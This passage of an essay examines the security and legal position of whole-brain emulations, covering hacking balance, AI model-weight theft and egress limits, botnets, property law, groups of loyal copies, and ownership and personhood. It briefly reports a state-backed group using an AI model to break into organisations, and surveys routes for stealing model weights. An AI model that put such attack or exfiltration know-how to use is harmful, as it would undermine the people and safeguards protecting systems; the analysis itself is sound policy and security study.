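Eckersley and Sandberg's condition concerns the attacker-defender balance, which is how hard computers are to break into compared with how hard they are to protect. AI has changed both sides since 2013. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its model to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. The next month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models were completing about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks. Less than two years earlier they had completed about a tenth, and they have improved further since the report.

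Defenders can use the same abilities. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, automated systems searched large open-source programs for flaws the organisers had planted. The finalists' systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. A developer can run such tools before releasing a program, while an attacker has to wait for the release, so better tools could favour the defender of new software, though they mainly help attackers of old software that nobody maintains.

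AI may help most with proving that software meets its specification. A computer can check such a proof, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. People would still have to read the specification and decide whether it sets the right requirements. If AI cut the work of proof by a factor of 100, the million lines that would have taken 2,300 person-years would take 23, and an ordinary company could produce proofs for an emulation's most important software.

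Some flaws can't be fixed with software, though. AMD could fix Fabricked with new firmware, but no software will fix DDRop on servers already in use. A host that wants to exploit a hardware flaw also has no reason to replace the hardware. So AI seems likely to improve protection against intruders more than against hosts.

Eckersley worried that an attacker might fool an AI system in charge of security, much as a con artist fools a receptionist, and that the weakness would go unnoticed until someone exploited it. He wanted people to keep backups of critical systems disconnected from any network and to gain experience using AI to guard valuable targets.

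It also matters whether security improves before emulations are stored. If the yearly chance that someone steals a given file starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that it is ever stolen is about 19%, and almost all of that risk comes in the first few years. A company that loses customer records can recover when security improves, but better security can't take a stolen emulation back from the thief. So even people who are optimistic about computer security should hesitate to store complete human scans while attackers have the advantage.

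### The protection of AI models

The weights of a large AI model are the closest existing thing to an emulation file. They are valuable and easy to copy, and they must be in the memory of the chips that run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, identified 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff and tampering with equipment on its way to the customer. They defined five levels of security by the attackers each could withstand. They judged that nobody could yet reach the highest level, which would withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

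Restricted access has failed in at least one well-known case. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about two weeks someone had posted them for anyone to download, and Meta could not recall them.

RAND's advice included keeping few copies of a model's weights, giving few people access to them, and using confidential computing. Developers have since adopted some measures of this kind. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights.

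Such a bandwidth limit should protect an emulation far better than it protects model weights, because the file is much bigger. At 10 megabits per second, roughly enough for a good video call, a thief would take about nine days to send out one terabyte of model weights. Sending out an emulation of 3 to 5 petabytes would take 76 to 127 years. An emulation could talk and do office work through a connection that slow, whereas an AI company needs a faster one to answer millions of customers at once. Carrying the emulation out by hand would take 100 to 170 disks of 30 terabytes each, which someone at the door should notice.

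This is one of the better reasons for optimism about stopping outside intruders, but it depends on the file staying large. Better compression, or the discovery that a faithful emulation needs less detail, would help a thief as well as the owner. Backups also have to leave the building, and a thief might intercept one. The limit does not constrain the host.

### Whether open code is more secure

Open code helps both friendly outsiders and attackers find mistakes. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the security engineer Ross Anderson showed that the two effects cancel out under idealised conditions.

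In his model, someone searching a large program that has been tested for t hours finds further flaws at a rate of K/t, where K is a constant. Suppose hiding the code makes everyone's searching λ times less effective. The testers' t hours then count for only t/λ, so more flaws remain, and a searcher who could read the code would find them at a rate of Kλ/t. But the attacker can't read it and is also λ times less effective, which brings the rate back to K/t. Openness therefore makes a difference only if it helps one side more than the other. A closed project has an advantage if its own staff can read the code and attackers can't, and an open project has one if it attracts many more honest readers than hostile ones.

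The evidence doesn't show that open code is more secure in general. In *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011), Guido Schryen compared published vulnerabilities in 17 open and closed programs. He found no significant difference in severity, and how well a vendor repaired flaws seemed to depend more on its policy than on whether the code was open. Such studies count only reported flaws. A program with many reports may be badly written or may have had careful readers, and a closed program's owner can repair flaws without announcing them. Open and closed programs also differ in size, age, users and funding. These comparisons can therefore rule out a very large security advantage for either kind, but not a moderate one.

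Individual cases give evidence both for and against the security of open code. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years, although much of the web relied on the code and anyone could read it. In 2024, someone who had spent years gaining a volunteer's trust added a back door to XZ Utils, an open compression tool. An engineer investigating a delay of about half a second found the back door before it had spread widely, partly because he could examine the code. Fewer than 500 people work on emulation worldwide, so open emulation software might have few expert readers unless a project paid for reviews or had AI systems do them.

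If one open program became the standard, a single flaw could also expose everyone. Eckersley considered it an open question whether such a monoculture is more dangerous than a variety of systems. Suppose a heavily tested standard program has a 1% chance of a disastrous flaw, and ten less tested programs each have an independent 5% chance. With the ten programs, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 40%, and each person's risk is five times as high. But the standard program carries a 1% chance of losing every emulation at once, which is practically impossible with ten.

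A project can publish the layers that protect an emulation without publishing the software that runs it. The kernel, the encryption and the attestation system have many other uses, so more people would read their code than would read the code of a neuron simulator. Learning how these layers work would not enable an attacker to run a stolen emulation. An emulation's owner also has a reason to insist on seeing the code, since attestation is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the attested software does.

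## Whether property rights in computing power can be enforced

A running emulation uses processor time for as long as it exists, and someone has to supply that time. If processor time has to be bought, the number of emulations depends on what they can earn or what their backers will spend. If it is easy to steal, the emulations best at stealing it multiply fastest. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore treat enforceable property rights as a separate condition for safety. One of their scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a post on a science-fiction forum.

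Competition would make theft more rewarding. Like Bostrom, Shulman expects copying to push an emulation's wages down to the cost of its hardware. If two emulations each earn $1 an hour on hardware that rents for $1 an hour, the honest one has nothing left to pay for a second copy. The other steals its hardware time, so it can keep the whole dollar, or offer to work for 50 cents and take the honest one's job. After enough rounds of copying, most emulations might be descended from thieves.

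In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected the population of emulations to grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them, provided that someone paid the factories. A thief could take existing machines without waiting or paying for new ones.

### A simple model of theft

Suppose that each month a thief can use each stolen machine to steal *a* more, while defenders recover a fraction *b* of the stolen machines. A thief who starts with *S* stolen machines has *S*(1 + *a* − *b*) after one month and *S*(1 + *a* − *b*)^12 after a year.

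Suppose a thief can use every ten stolen machines to steal three more each month. If defenders recover 20% of the stolen machines each month, the thief's stock grows by 10% a month, and 1,000 machines become about 3,140 in a year. If defenders recover 40%, the stock shrinks by 10% a month, and only about 280 are left after a year. Defenders therefore have to recover machines faster than the thief takes new ones, but they don't have to prevent every theft. A modest change in either rate can reverse the outcome.

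The model leaves out several things, including the limited supply of badly protected machines. If theft gets harder in proportion to the share of these machines already stolen, then with a at 0.3 and b at 0.2, the growth stops once a third of them are stolen.

Police also tend to recover stolen machines in bursts. If they do nothing for a year, a thief's 1,000 machines become about 23,300. If they then recover 90% of them at once, the thief still has 2,330, more than at the start, and can replace the losses in under nine months.

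The biggest omission is that an emulation could steal enough linked computers to run another copy of itself, which would be another skilled intruder. When criminals hijack more computers today, the number of criminals stays the same. Defenders could copy their best staff too, but they would have to pay for the computing power.

### How much thieves take today

Most published figures count infected devices. In July 2025 Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than 10 million Android devices, many of them cheap television boxes. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that criminals control remotely without the owners' knowledge.

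Another botnet, Kimwolf, gives a rough idea of real growth rates. The network company Lumen counted about 800,000 infected devices in mid-October 2025, and the security firm Synthient counted more than two million by early January 2026. If the two counts are comparable, Kimwolf grew by over 40% a month, even though Lumen was blocking traffic to hundreds of its control servers. In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted the servers behind Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices.

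The supply of vulnerable devices is unlikely to run out soon. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that the chips handling radio signals in mobile phones had well-documented bugs that let attackers take over a phone remotely. He knew of no credible plan to make secure chips.

Television boxes can't compute much, so botnet operators mostly sell access to the boxes' internet connections or use them to flood websites with traffic. Unauthorised cryptocurrency mining is closer to theft of computing power. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) examined about a million malicious mining programs from a twelve-year period and found earnings of about $57 million. This total includes only traceable payments, so the true figure is higher.

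Cloud computing gives thieves access to better machines. In August 2025 an American court sentenced Charles Parks to a year and a day in prison for tricking two cloud companies out of more than $3.5 million worth of computing. He had used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. That is under 30 cents for each dollar of computing, so the mining was profitable only because he didn't pay for the machines.

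Other thieves break into existing cloud accounts. In November 2025 Amazon detected intruders using stolen passwords and keys to mine cryptocurrency on its customers' accounts, in some cases within ten minutes of getting in. They also turned on a setting that protects machines from being shut down, which the owners had to turn off before they could stop the mining. Still, a cloud company can cut off a thief within minutes of noticing the theft, while the owner of a hijacked television box may never notice it.

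Thieves have also begun to steal access to AI models. In 2024 the security firm Sysdig estimated that someone with a stolen account could run up charges of more than $46,000 a day. That December, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen keys to enter its AI service and resold the access. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the firm Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions against decoy AI servers. A thief with one of these accounts can query a model but can't load other software onto the chips. If companies sold emulated labour in the same way, thieves could steal hours of work without having a copy of the emulation file.

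### Whether stolen machines could run an emulation

Nobody has tried to run anything like an emulation on stolen machines, so what follows is an inference from the running-cost estimate given earlier.

A botnet of household devices almost certainly couldn't run a whole-brain emulation. If each television box held one gigabyte, the 3 to 5 petabytes of synapse data would need three to five million boxes, more than the Kimwolf botnet had in January. If each box performed 50 billion operations a second, two million of them would match only about a hundred H100s, and the emulation would need an estimated 10,000 to 40,000.

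The distance between the machines is a worse problem, because they have to exchange messages at every step of a tenth of a millisecond. A message between two homes might take 50 milliseconds. Waiting that long at every step would make the emulation 500 times slower than a living brain, so emulating one day would take about 16 months. Signals between distant neurons take a millisecond or more anyway, so a program might exchange messages a tenth as often and emulate the day in 50 days. But better engineering can't remove the delay entirely, because light in a glass fibre covers only about 20 kilometres in a tenth of a millisecond.

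Hijacked data-centre machines are more suitable for running an emulation because their owners have already linked them. In November 2025 the security firm Oligo described a campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, in which attackers took over clusters running Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work across many machines. The attackers used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency and attack others. Oligo found more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, though many are probably small or unconnected to one another.

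For now, the amount of computing an emulation needs also protects against this kind of theft. A data-centre owner would soon notice 20,000 missing chips that could be earning $40,000 an hour. All the computing that Parks obtained would have run one emulation for between two days and a week. A gang could instead sell its botnet's output and rent proper hardware, but the $57 million that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil traced would pay for only one to four months of emulation.

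This protection will weaken as chips improve. Running an emulation on one chip instead of 10,000 to 40,000 would take 13 to 15 doublings in chip performance, or about 27 to 31 years at two years per doubling. After that, a thief could run an emulation on almost any stolen server, and slow links between servers would hardly matter. A hardware surplus is therefore dangerous partly because it makes small thefts worthwhile.

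### What the law protects

Computer owners have a legal right to stop some unauthorised uses, but in American civil law that right is narrower than one might expect. The best-known decision is the Supreme Court of California's *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails over 21 months to as many as 35,000 Intel addresses, criticising how the company treated its employees. Intel sued him for trespass to chattels, or interference with someone's movable property.

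Hamidi won by four votes to three. He had not broken through any security barrier, and Intel's computers had worked normally throughout. Employees had spent time reading and discussing his messages, but the court held that this did not injure the computers. To win, an owner must show that the intruder damaged the machine, made it work less well or deprived the owner of its use for a substantial time.

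The court accepted that taking processing power can meet this test. It distinguished Hamidi's emails from bulk advertising, which had used up processing power on internet providers' machines. It also approved an earlier decision against two teenagers whose computer dialled a telephone company about 1,300 times in seven hours, guessing access codes, until paying customers couldn't get a line.

By this reasoning, someone who filled a company's servers with emulations would clearly be liable, but a thief who used only idle time would be harder to sue. The ShadowRay attackers reportedly limited their programs to about 60% of a machine's processor to avoid attention. The machine's owner might point to the electricity bill, since the court remarked that Intel had shown no added running cost. The decision doesn't settle whether that would be enough.

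Critics of the ruling wanted a stronger right to exclude. The law professor Richard Epstein argued that owners should be able to keep people off a server, as landowners can keep people off land, even if those people do no harm. One of the dissenting judges likened Hamidi to a man who walks into a private mailroom and takes over the mail cart. But Dan Burk and other scholars feared that an absolute right to exclude would stifle ordinary communication.

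Epstein's rule would deal with the thief who uses idle computer time, but it would also help a host silence the emulations on its machines. An emulation that wrote to other copies on the same servers to complain about how the host treated them would be in much the same position as Hamidi.

The tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue) protects files less well than processor time. In 2022 a California appeals court applied the *Hamidi* rule to people whose confidential legal files had been copied from another company's computers. It held that the copying had not injured their property in the required sense. A person whose emulation file was stolen would probably have to rely on other laws, such as privacy or trade secret law.

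Criminal law covers much of what this tort misses, so stealing processor time is already illegal in most serious cases. California, for example, punishes anyone who knowingly uses computer services without permission, and Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud. But Eckersley and Sandberg's condition is that owners can enforce their rights in practice, which depends on finding thieves and getting the machines back. Intel knew Hamidi's name and could write to him, but many botnet operators are anonymous or live where foreign police can't arrest them.

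### Taking back a hijacked network

When the police can't reach someone who is stealing computing power, they can sometimes take over the network of hijacked computers. *Botnet Takedowns and the Fourth Amendment* (Zeitlin, 2015) describes the usual method, in which investigators seize the central servers that the criminals use to send orders, then use the criminals' own software to shut the botnet down. After obtaining warrants, the FBI used this method with French police in January 2025 to remove a program called PlugX from about 4,250 American computers.

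Companies also use civil courts to take over the internet addresses that infected machines contact for instructions. In May 2025 Microsoft and several governments seized or blocked about 2,300 such addresses used by Lumma, a program that steals passwords. Microsoft had found Lumma on 394,000 computers in the space of two months.

The effect of takedowns is often temporary. Lumma was active again within weeks. Police in several countries took down Emotet, one of the largest botnets of its time, in January 2021, and its operators were rebuilding it by November. After Kimwolf lost its control addresses several times in December 2025, its operators published new ones through a blockchain, a shared record that no single company can delete. In the growth model, takedowns raise *b* sharply for a short time, but *a* often stays the same because the operators are free and the devices are still vulnerable.

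Zeitlin argues that American police could go further than they had by 2015. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches and seizures, but the owner of an infected computer has no legal interest in keeping the malicious software, so deleting it isn't a seizure. Sending commands to the computer isn't a search unless the computer sends information back to the police.

If the software on the stolen machines were a person, deleting it would be far more serious. The running copy might be a victim too, stolen and forced to work. The police could try to retrieve its saved state before clearing the machines, but by Zeitlin's test that would be a search, because they would receive information. Sending a file of 3 to 5 petabytes at 10 gigabits per second would also take 28 to 46 days. It would be more practical to pause the copy, store it on the spot and let a court decide what to do with it. The owner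 would be without that storage in the meantime, so a thief could make recovery harder by putting people on the stolen machines.

### Why emulations might uphold the law

Enforcement is easier if few people want to steal, and Hanson thinks most emulations would have good reasons not to. In 1994 he compared the fear that they would refuse to repay their loans and seize other people's capital to fearing that today's children will refuse to repay their student loans, or that short people will kill tall people tonight. Many groups could take over if their members acted together, but they rarely try. Short people, for example, would have to worry about which group would be next, and some of their closest friends are tall.

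Emulations themselves would also need protection. Hanson warned that if pirates stole one copy of a person, millions of copies of that person might be tortured into working as slaves. His blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman, argues that even copies that never stole from one another would need property rights against copies of other people, who might rob or enslave them. Once courts and police exist for that purpose, using them for disputes within a group of copies would add little to the cost.

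Biological humans and emulations would borrow, lend and sell through the same institutions. This would protect the humans, because an emulation that helped to take a human's shares would weaken the rules that protect its own shares.

Hanson also suggests ways to deter theft. Lenders could refuse to deal with an emulation if another copy of the same person had deliberately defaulted. The law could hold all the copies responsible for a crime by one of them, punishing them with fines where possible, and the copies could insure themselves against this liability. Copies would then have a reason to watch one another. The threat of losing credit is weaker against emulations that have already stolen enough computing power to do without loans.

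Copies can also agree to the terms of their lives before they start running. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson imagines an emulation that accepts a starting sum and agrees that its life will end when it can no longer pay. He compares this to farmers, who long faced starvation if their land didn't feed them. But starving farmers have sometimes stolen food, and an emulation with one paid hour left has little to lose by stealing another hour. Hanson expects some selection for emulations that accept such deals peacefully.

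His comparison with short and tall people is weakest on money. In his scenario, humans stop working and live off their capital, including loans to emulations, while many emulations earn barely enough to keep running, whereas tall people don't live on interest paid by short people. Respect for property within a group also doesn't always extend to outsiders. European settlers in North America kept careful land records among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there.

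Hanson says violence is more common between groups that live apart, and that slaves and other sharply segregated classes have rebelled. He therefore advises against banishing emulations to space or the sea, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. His case for expecting peace depends partly on humans and emulations not living apart, which may be hard to achieve because he expects emulations to settle into communities that run at higher speeds. To an emulation running at five times human speed, an hour's meeting with a human would feel like five hours, so few emulations would choose to have many human friends.

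### Groups that could coordinate without the law

Shulman worries about what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The testing and resetting described earlier would keep the members' motives the same, so the copies could work together even without laws, courts or contracts.

Existing institutions rely heavily on conspirators having different interests. Suppose fifty people know about a theft of computing power, and each has an independent 2% chance per month of telling the police. The chance that at least one of them tells the police in a given month is 64%. If the fifty are copies started from the same loyal state, they will mostly decide alike, and the chance could be close to 2%. Safeguards that need several people to agree would fail in the same way. In the earlier example of a key divided among five keepers, the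 chance that three would betray the owner was 0.9% because they decided independently. If the five were copies of one person with a 10% chance of betrayal, the chance could be close to 10%.

Threats would also work differently, since a copy that expects to be deleted this evening has little reason to fear prison. Shulman gives the extreme case of a country that can destroy its rival but would lose 90% of its inhabitants to retaliation. Self-interested citizens would each face a 90% chance of death. For a superorganism, the loss would be no worse than routine deletion and replacement, since it could restore its members as it built new hardware. A large enough fine might still deter it, because it cares about its total resources.

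Only a few people would need to agree to live like this, since each could supply any number of copies. Shulman points to a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone with that view might regard being deleted and restarted from last night's saved state as no worse than forgetting an evening of drinking. Others might accept it for a cause, as soldiers do.

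Shulman thinks that in a market where wages barely cover hardware, even a modest advantage in productivity would let one group outbid everyone else for computing power. That group could make life unaffordable for other emulations without stealing any hardware. Eckersley and Sandberg's condition that property rights be enforceable does not cover this case, because such rights would protect people only from theft.

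On the other hand, a superorganism might support property rights. It could limit its own copying to keep its wages high, and it wouldn't need patents or copyright to stop its members from undercutting one another. Shulman also suggests that superorganisms could supply the police needed to regulate other emulations. If members are loyal enough to commit a theft without informing on one another, they could also guard a data centre without taking bribes. Whether the group protected property or stole it would depend largely on whose values it had.

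### The premise on which they differ

Hanson and Shulman agree that copies of one person would cooperate more easily, but disagree about whether a very large group can keep its values the same with reasonable effort. Shulman thinks it can, because a saved state preserves a copy's motives and resetting the copy to that state removes any drift. Hanson thinks the effort required rises steeply with scale. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he observes that a single brain has more unified values than a family or a species, and that a team or a firm has more unified values than a nation.

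He gives several reasons why copying might not change this. A mind's values may not be stored separately from its skills, so a copy that adapts to a new job may come to want different things, and finding and correcting the differences could be expensive. Human minds already seem well adapted to working in loyal teams, so adapting them further might reduce their mental agility. People who share values can still fail to coordinate. And property, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains that Shulman describes.

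Resetting copies discards some of their experience. Suppose a thousand copies work for a month, each on a different problem, and the group then restarts all of them from the state of the best one. The group keeps what that copy learned and whatever the other 999 wrote down, but loses the rest of their experience because no one knows how to merge the copies into one mind. A group that skipped the resets would keep the experience but risk losing the copies' loyalty.

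A guard who checks passes or a soldier with simple orders can start fresh every morning, but someone who breaks into well-defended computers has to keep learning because the defenders change their methods. Loyal copies would therefore be more useful for holding stolen machines than for stealing new ones. Shulman's method partly overcomes this limit, since the group can save a copy again after it has learned something and use that version as the new starting point.

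Researchers could measure the drift once a few emulations existed. They could start many copies from one state, give them different jobs and test how soon their loyalties diverged. If divergence took years, a group could reset its members rarely and lose little experience, and Shulman would probably be right. If it took days, large groups would need something like ordinary law to stay together.

Some precautions make sense in either case. A data centre could require that the people holding its keys come from different originals, and the police could treat two copies of one person as a single witness. Both rules work only if someone knows who is a copy of whom, and thieves would have a strong reason to hide that.

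## Who would own a brain scan, its copies and the machines they run on

Property rights in a machine protect its owner, but an emulation may own nothing. If a company owns the servers, good policing protects them from thieves, but the company can still pause, copy, alter or sell the people running on them. The police would also help the company stop anyone who tried to get those people out. Eckersley and Sandberg wanted enforceable rights to processor time for the sake of political stability, but a well-policed trade in enslaved emulations could also be quite stable.

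### Four claims to one running copy

The scanned person could claim the scan, the developer could claim the software, the host could claim the machine, and the emulation could claim itself. The emulation needs the scan file, the software and the machine to run, so anyone who controls one of them can stop it.

The scanned person's claim to ownership is weaker than most people would expect. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), doctors had turned cells from John Moore, a leukaemia patient, into a patented cell line without telling him. The Supreme Court of California let Moore sue over the concealment but held that he no longer owned the cells. A court might likewise hold that a person no longer owns their brain once technicians have sliced and imaged it, so the person's rights would depend heavily on what they signed beforehand.

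Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, expects that making many emulations of one person would be cheaper than scanning many people, since the scan needs doing only once. Whoever holds a good scan would therefore have a reason to sell copies of the same person repeatedly. A company could also weaken each donor's claim by averaging many brains into one emulation, so that no donor could call the result theirs.

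The developer's copyright covers the simulation software but not the file that runs on it, much as the maker of a word processor doesn't own its customers' letters. A scanning company would probably fail to get American copyright in the file, because copyright requires some originality. A federal appeals court held in *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008) that accurate digital models of cars had none, and a brain scan is also supposed to be an accurate copy. The company could still protect the file as a trade secret, but only until it became public.

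The host has the simplest claim, because it owns or leases the machine and can normally switch off a customer who doesn't pay.

Sandberg argues for an emulation's claim to own itself. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he points out that anyone with access to the computer can erase or change an emulation, or copy it without its knowledge, and that its survival depends on hardware it may not control. He recommends strict privacy, and says that the emulation should either own its hardware or have legal protection for it, because the hardware is in a sense its body. He also discusses self-ownership in a book chapter of the same year, *Being Nice to Software Animals and Babies*. Gizmodo, reporting on one of his talks, adds that people may also dispute who owns the scans.

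Owning its hardware would protect an emulation less than owning a body protects a human, because the emulation's file could still be copied to another machine, and that machine's owner would control the new copy. Sandberg's proposal therefore needs both of its parts, privacy for the file and control of the hardware.

### What an owner could do

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company called OpenMind that builds an emulation, Emma, from the scans of thousands of volunteers. The company wants to make her safe and useful before it sells her labour. Its staff put her in virtual worlds and let her believe she has escaped. When she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. They make her afraid whenever she has thoughts they don't want, until she stops having those thoughts. When she asks to leave the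 research centre, they refuse.

Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this story:

- creating Emma for the company's purposes, knowing what it will do to her
- destroying earlier versions of her
- making her suffer
- deceiving her
- brainwashing her
- watching her behaviour and thoughts constantly
- exploiting her labour
- confining her
- stunting her abilities
- denying her any political or legal standing, including the right to own property or make contracts

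The list covers copying only indirectly, under destruction, because the company makes many versions of Emma and deletes whole ones. Sandberg goes further and treats illicit copying as a violation in itself, even if nobody harms the copy.

Owning the hardware she runs on would help protect Emma from confinement and exploitation, since she could refuse to work and OpenMind would need her permission to keep her there. It would do little to prevent brainwashing, because OpenMind could alter her until she gladly signed the hardware over. Bradley and Saad argue that consent produced by deception and brainwashing is worth little. An emulation's property would therefore need protection even from transfers the emulation agreed to, at least while anyone else could edit its brain.

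OpenMind might answer that Emma's life is good on balance, especially if it gives her a great deal of pleasure to make up for the tests. Bradley and Saad doubt that anyone would pay for this in practice. They also quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle him to steal $1,000 from her. A gift to one person also doesn't compensate another for a theft, so a pleasant life for the final Emma does nothing for the versions that OpenMind deleted.

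OpenMind could also plead the pressure of competition, and open development would strengthen that defence by giving it more rivals.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) is less worried about slavery, because low wages would leave an owner little profit. But he expects wages to fall only to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware. If an emulation's hardware costs $20 an hour and its work is worth $80, a slave owner keeps the other $60. He also expects wages to fall this far only after about 1,000 humans have been scanned and are competing for jobs. Slavery would be most profitable before then, when the law would probably be least prepared for it.

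Thieves may also have motives other than profit. Hanson expects most emulations to fear torture and slavery, as already mentioned, and also the loss of what they had invested in their own training if their files were stolen. He expects a few to let anyone copy them. He thinks thefts would provoke great moral outrage and charitable efforts, which suggests that he expects some thefts to succeed.

### A host goes bankrupt

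Suppose a translator called Ruth arranges for a clinic to scan her brain after her death. A developer licenses the software, and a host runs her emulation on machines it bought with a bank loan. Machine time costs $20 an hour. The emulation earns $360 a day by working eight hours at $45 an hour, but running for 24 hours costs $480, so it falls $120 further behind each day. Then the host goes bankrupt, and a court-appointed trustee has to raise money for the creditors.

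The table gives a rough reading of American law. Nobody has tested it on an emulation.

| Claimant | Likely aim | Position today | If the simulation software is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's heirs | Recover the file, or erase it | Good if the host was only storing the file for them, poor if the host owns it | They can run the file elsewhere |
| Developer | Collect its licence fee | Can usually refuse to let the licence pass to a new host | It loses this veto |
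| Host's creditors | Empty the machines and sell them | Strong | Any copies they can sell are worth more, because any buyer can run them |
| Ruth's emulation | Keep running | None | It can run on any suitable machine that someone will provide |

With closed software, the developer could prevent Ruth's emulation from running even if her heirs recovered the file, found a new host and paid for a year in advance. Open software would protect the emulation from this, but it also makes the emulation easier to sell to a stranger if the host owns the file.

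Bankrupt companies routinely sell personal data. When the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it held the DNA data of millions of people. The court appointed a privacy ombudsman, and more than two dozen states objected to a sale without customers' consent. In June the judge approved a $305 million sale to a non-profit led by the company's co-founder. The non-profit promised to keep the existing privacy policy, and customers could delete their data. If an emulation were put up for sale this way, someone would need to ask it what it wanted, and it might not consider deletion an acceptable way to avoid the sale.

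The trustee could make the emulation profitable by running it only while it worked. Eight hours would cost $160 and leave $200 a day for the creditors. The emulation would experience each working day as starting the moment the last one ended, with no evenings and no sleep, though an emulated brain might need sleep. If the trustee restarted it each morning from a rested saved state, as in Shulman's scheme, it would lose the previous day's memories.

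The usual commercial answer is to switch the emulation off. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, describes a future in which an emulation that can no longer earn enough to support itself is erased, by choice or otherwise. Hanson thinks deleting a copy made a few hours ago is usually a small loss, while erasing every copy of a trained emulation might be a great one. The reviewer doubts that death could matter so little. For Ruth's emulation, it matters a great deal whether a recent backup exists and whether anyone will ever run it.

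Sandberg worries instead about emulations that nobody may switch off. BioEdge quotes his argument that if doctors may not switch off a human patient in some condition, the same rule applies to an emulation in that condition. The world could then have many emulated patients who need expensive machines and have little prospect of recovery.

Pausing the emulation would make this conflict much less urgent. The cheapest archival storage costs about $1 per terabyte per month, so storing a file of the size estimated earlier would cost $3,000 to $5,000 a month. At present prices, running the emulation for an hour would cost as much as storing it for 4 to 27 months. A bankruptcy court could reasonably order that nobody delete an emulation while there is money to store it, and count the storage cost as an expense of closing the business.

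American bankruptcy law already has a similar rule for patients. Since 2005, a trustee who closes a hospital or nursing home has had to make every reasonable effort to transfer its patients to a suitable institution nearby, and the cost of moving them is paid ahead of ordinary debts. This rule could be extended to emulations without settling whether they are legal persons, but someone would have to take them and run them, because a paused emulation that is never restarted is not much better off than a deleted one.

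Hanson suggests that emulations could retire cheaply by running slowly, because the cost of hardware falls roughly in proportion to speed. On present designs the cost might not fall that far, since every synapse has to stay in memory even if the emulation thinks slowly. Gizmodo's report also raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to run in real time so that it can take part in the rest of society. Ruth's emulation might survive at a hundredth of normal speed, but her children would grow old in what felt to it like a few months.

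### What neural-data laws protect

Several governments have passed laws on brain data, mainly because companies now sell headsets that record the brain's electrical activity. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. California's law covers information obtained by measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. A structural scan of a dead brain measures no activity, so the definition may not cover it, even though such a scan could reveal more than any other brain data. Colorado's wider category of biological data could include the brain's structure, but only if the holder intends to use the data to identify someone.

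Privacy law mostly protects the living. The European Union's data protection regulation does not apply to the dead, though member states may make their own rules. American rules protect medical records for 50 years after death, but they bind only health-care providers, insurers and their contractors. A destructive scan would therefore create the file at about the time the person's privacy rights began to disappear.

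Chile has gone furthest, amending its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a headset from Emotiv, an American company, and sued the firm for storing his brain recordings. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete them and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

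None of these laws makes an emulation the owner of anything. They give a person rights over data, but an emulation would be a person made of data. To claim those rights, it would have to show that it was the individual the law protects. If a court treated it only as data, like Girardi's, the court could order its deletion. A scanned person who was still alive could then use the right that protected Girardi to have their own emulation killed.

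### Legal personhood

*Human Rights for Cyberconscious Beings*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, notes that without protective laws the creator of conscious software is free to save and close or delete it. The most direct remedy is to recognise emulations as legal persons, who could own machines, make contracts and go to court.

Legal persons don't have to be human. Companies are legal persons, and in 2017 New Zealand gave legal personhood to the Whanganui River, with two guardians to act for it. But New York's highest court refused in 2022 to order a zoo to release an elephant called Happy, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting personhood to artificial intelligence. A lawyer for Ruth's emulation would have to argue that a human mind on a computer is different from both an animal and an artificial intelligence.

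Personhood would let the emulation take part in the bankruptcy case, but someone would still have to pay the $120 a day. Landlords can evict human tenants even though they are persons, so an emulation would also need a rule that allows a host to end its lease but not to destroy it.

Copying makes it harder to write a law that treats emulations as persons. Suppose an emulation owns $1 million and a thief makes 1,000 copies of it. If the original and the copies share the property equally, each gets about $999, and the thief has ruined the victim without taking any money. If the law gives the copies nothing, they are persons who own no machine to run on and are in the thief's possession. Deleting them would kill 1,000 people who had done nothing wrong. Open software would let more thieves do this, so a law that grants personhood would also have to set up a public fund to store the copies that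 police recover.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, doubts that new laws alone would protect emulations. Sandberg wants legal protection because people can't be trusted with unlimited power over emulations, but the same distrust applies to the officials who would enforce it. Chomanski points to disappointing evidence on child protection services and the committees that review research with human subjects. He would let emulations buy protection from competing agencies, or choose their citizenship, so that they could leave a bad protector for a better one.

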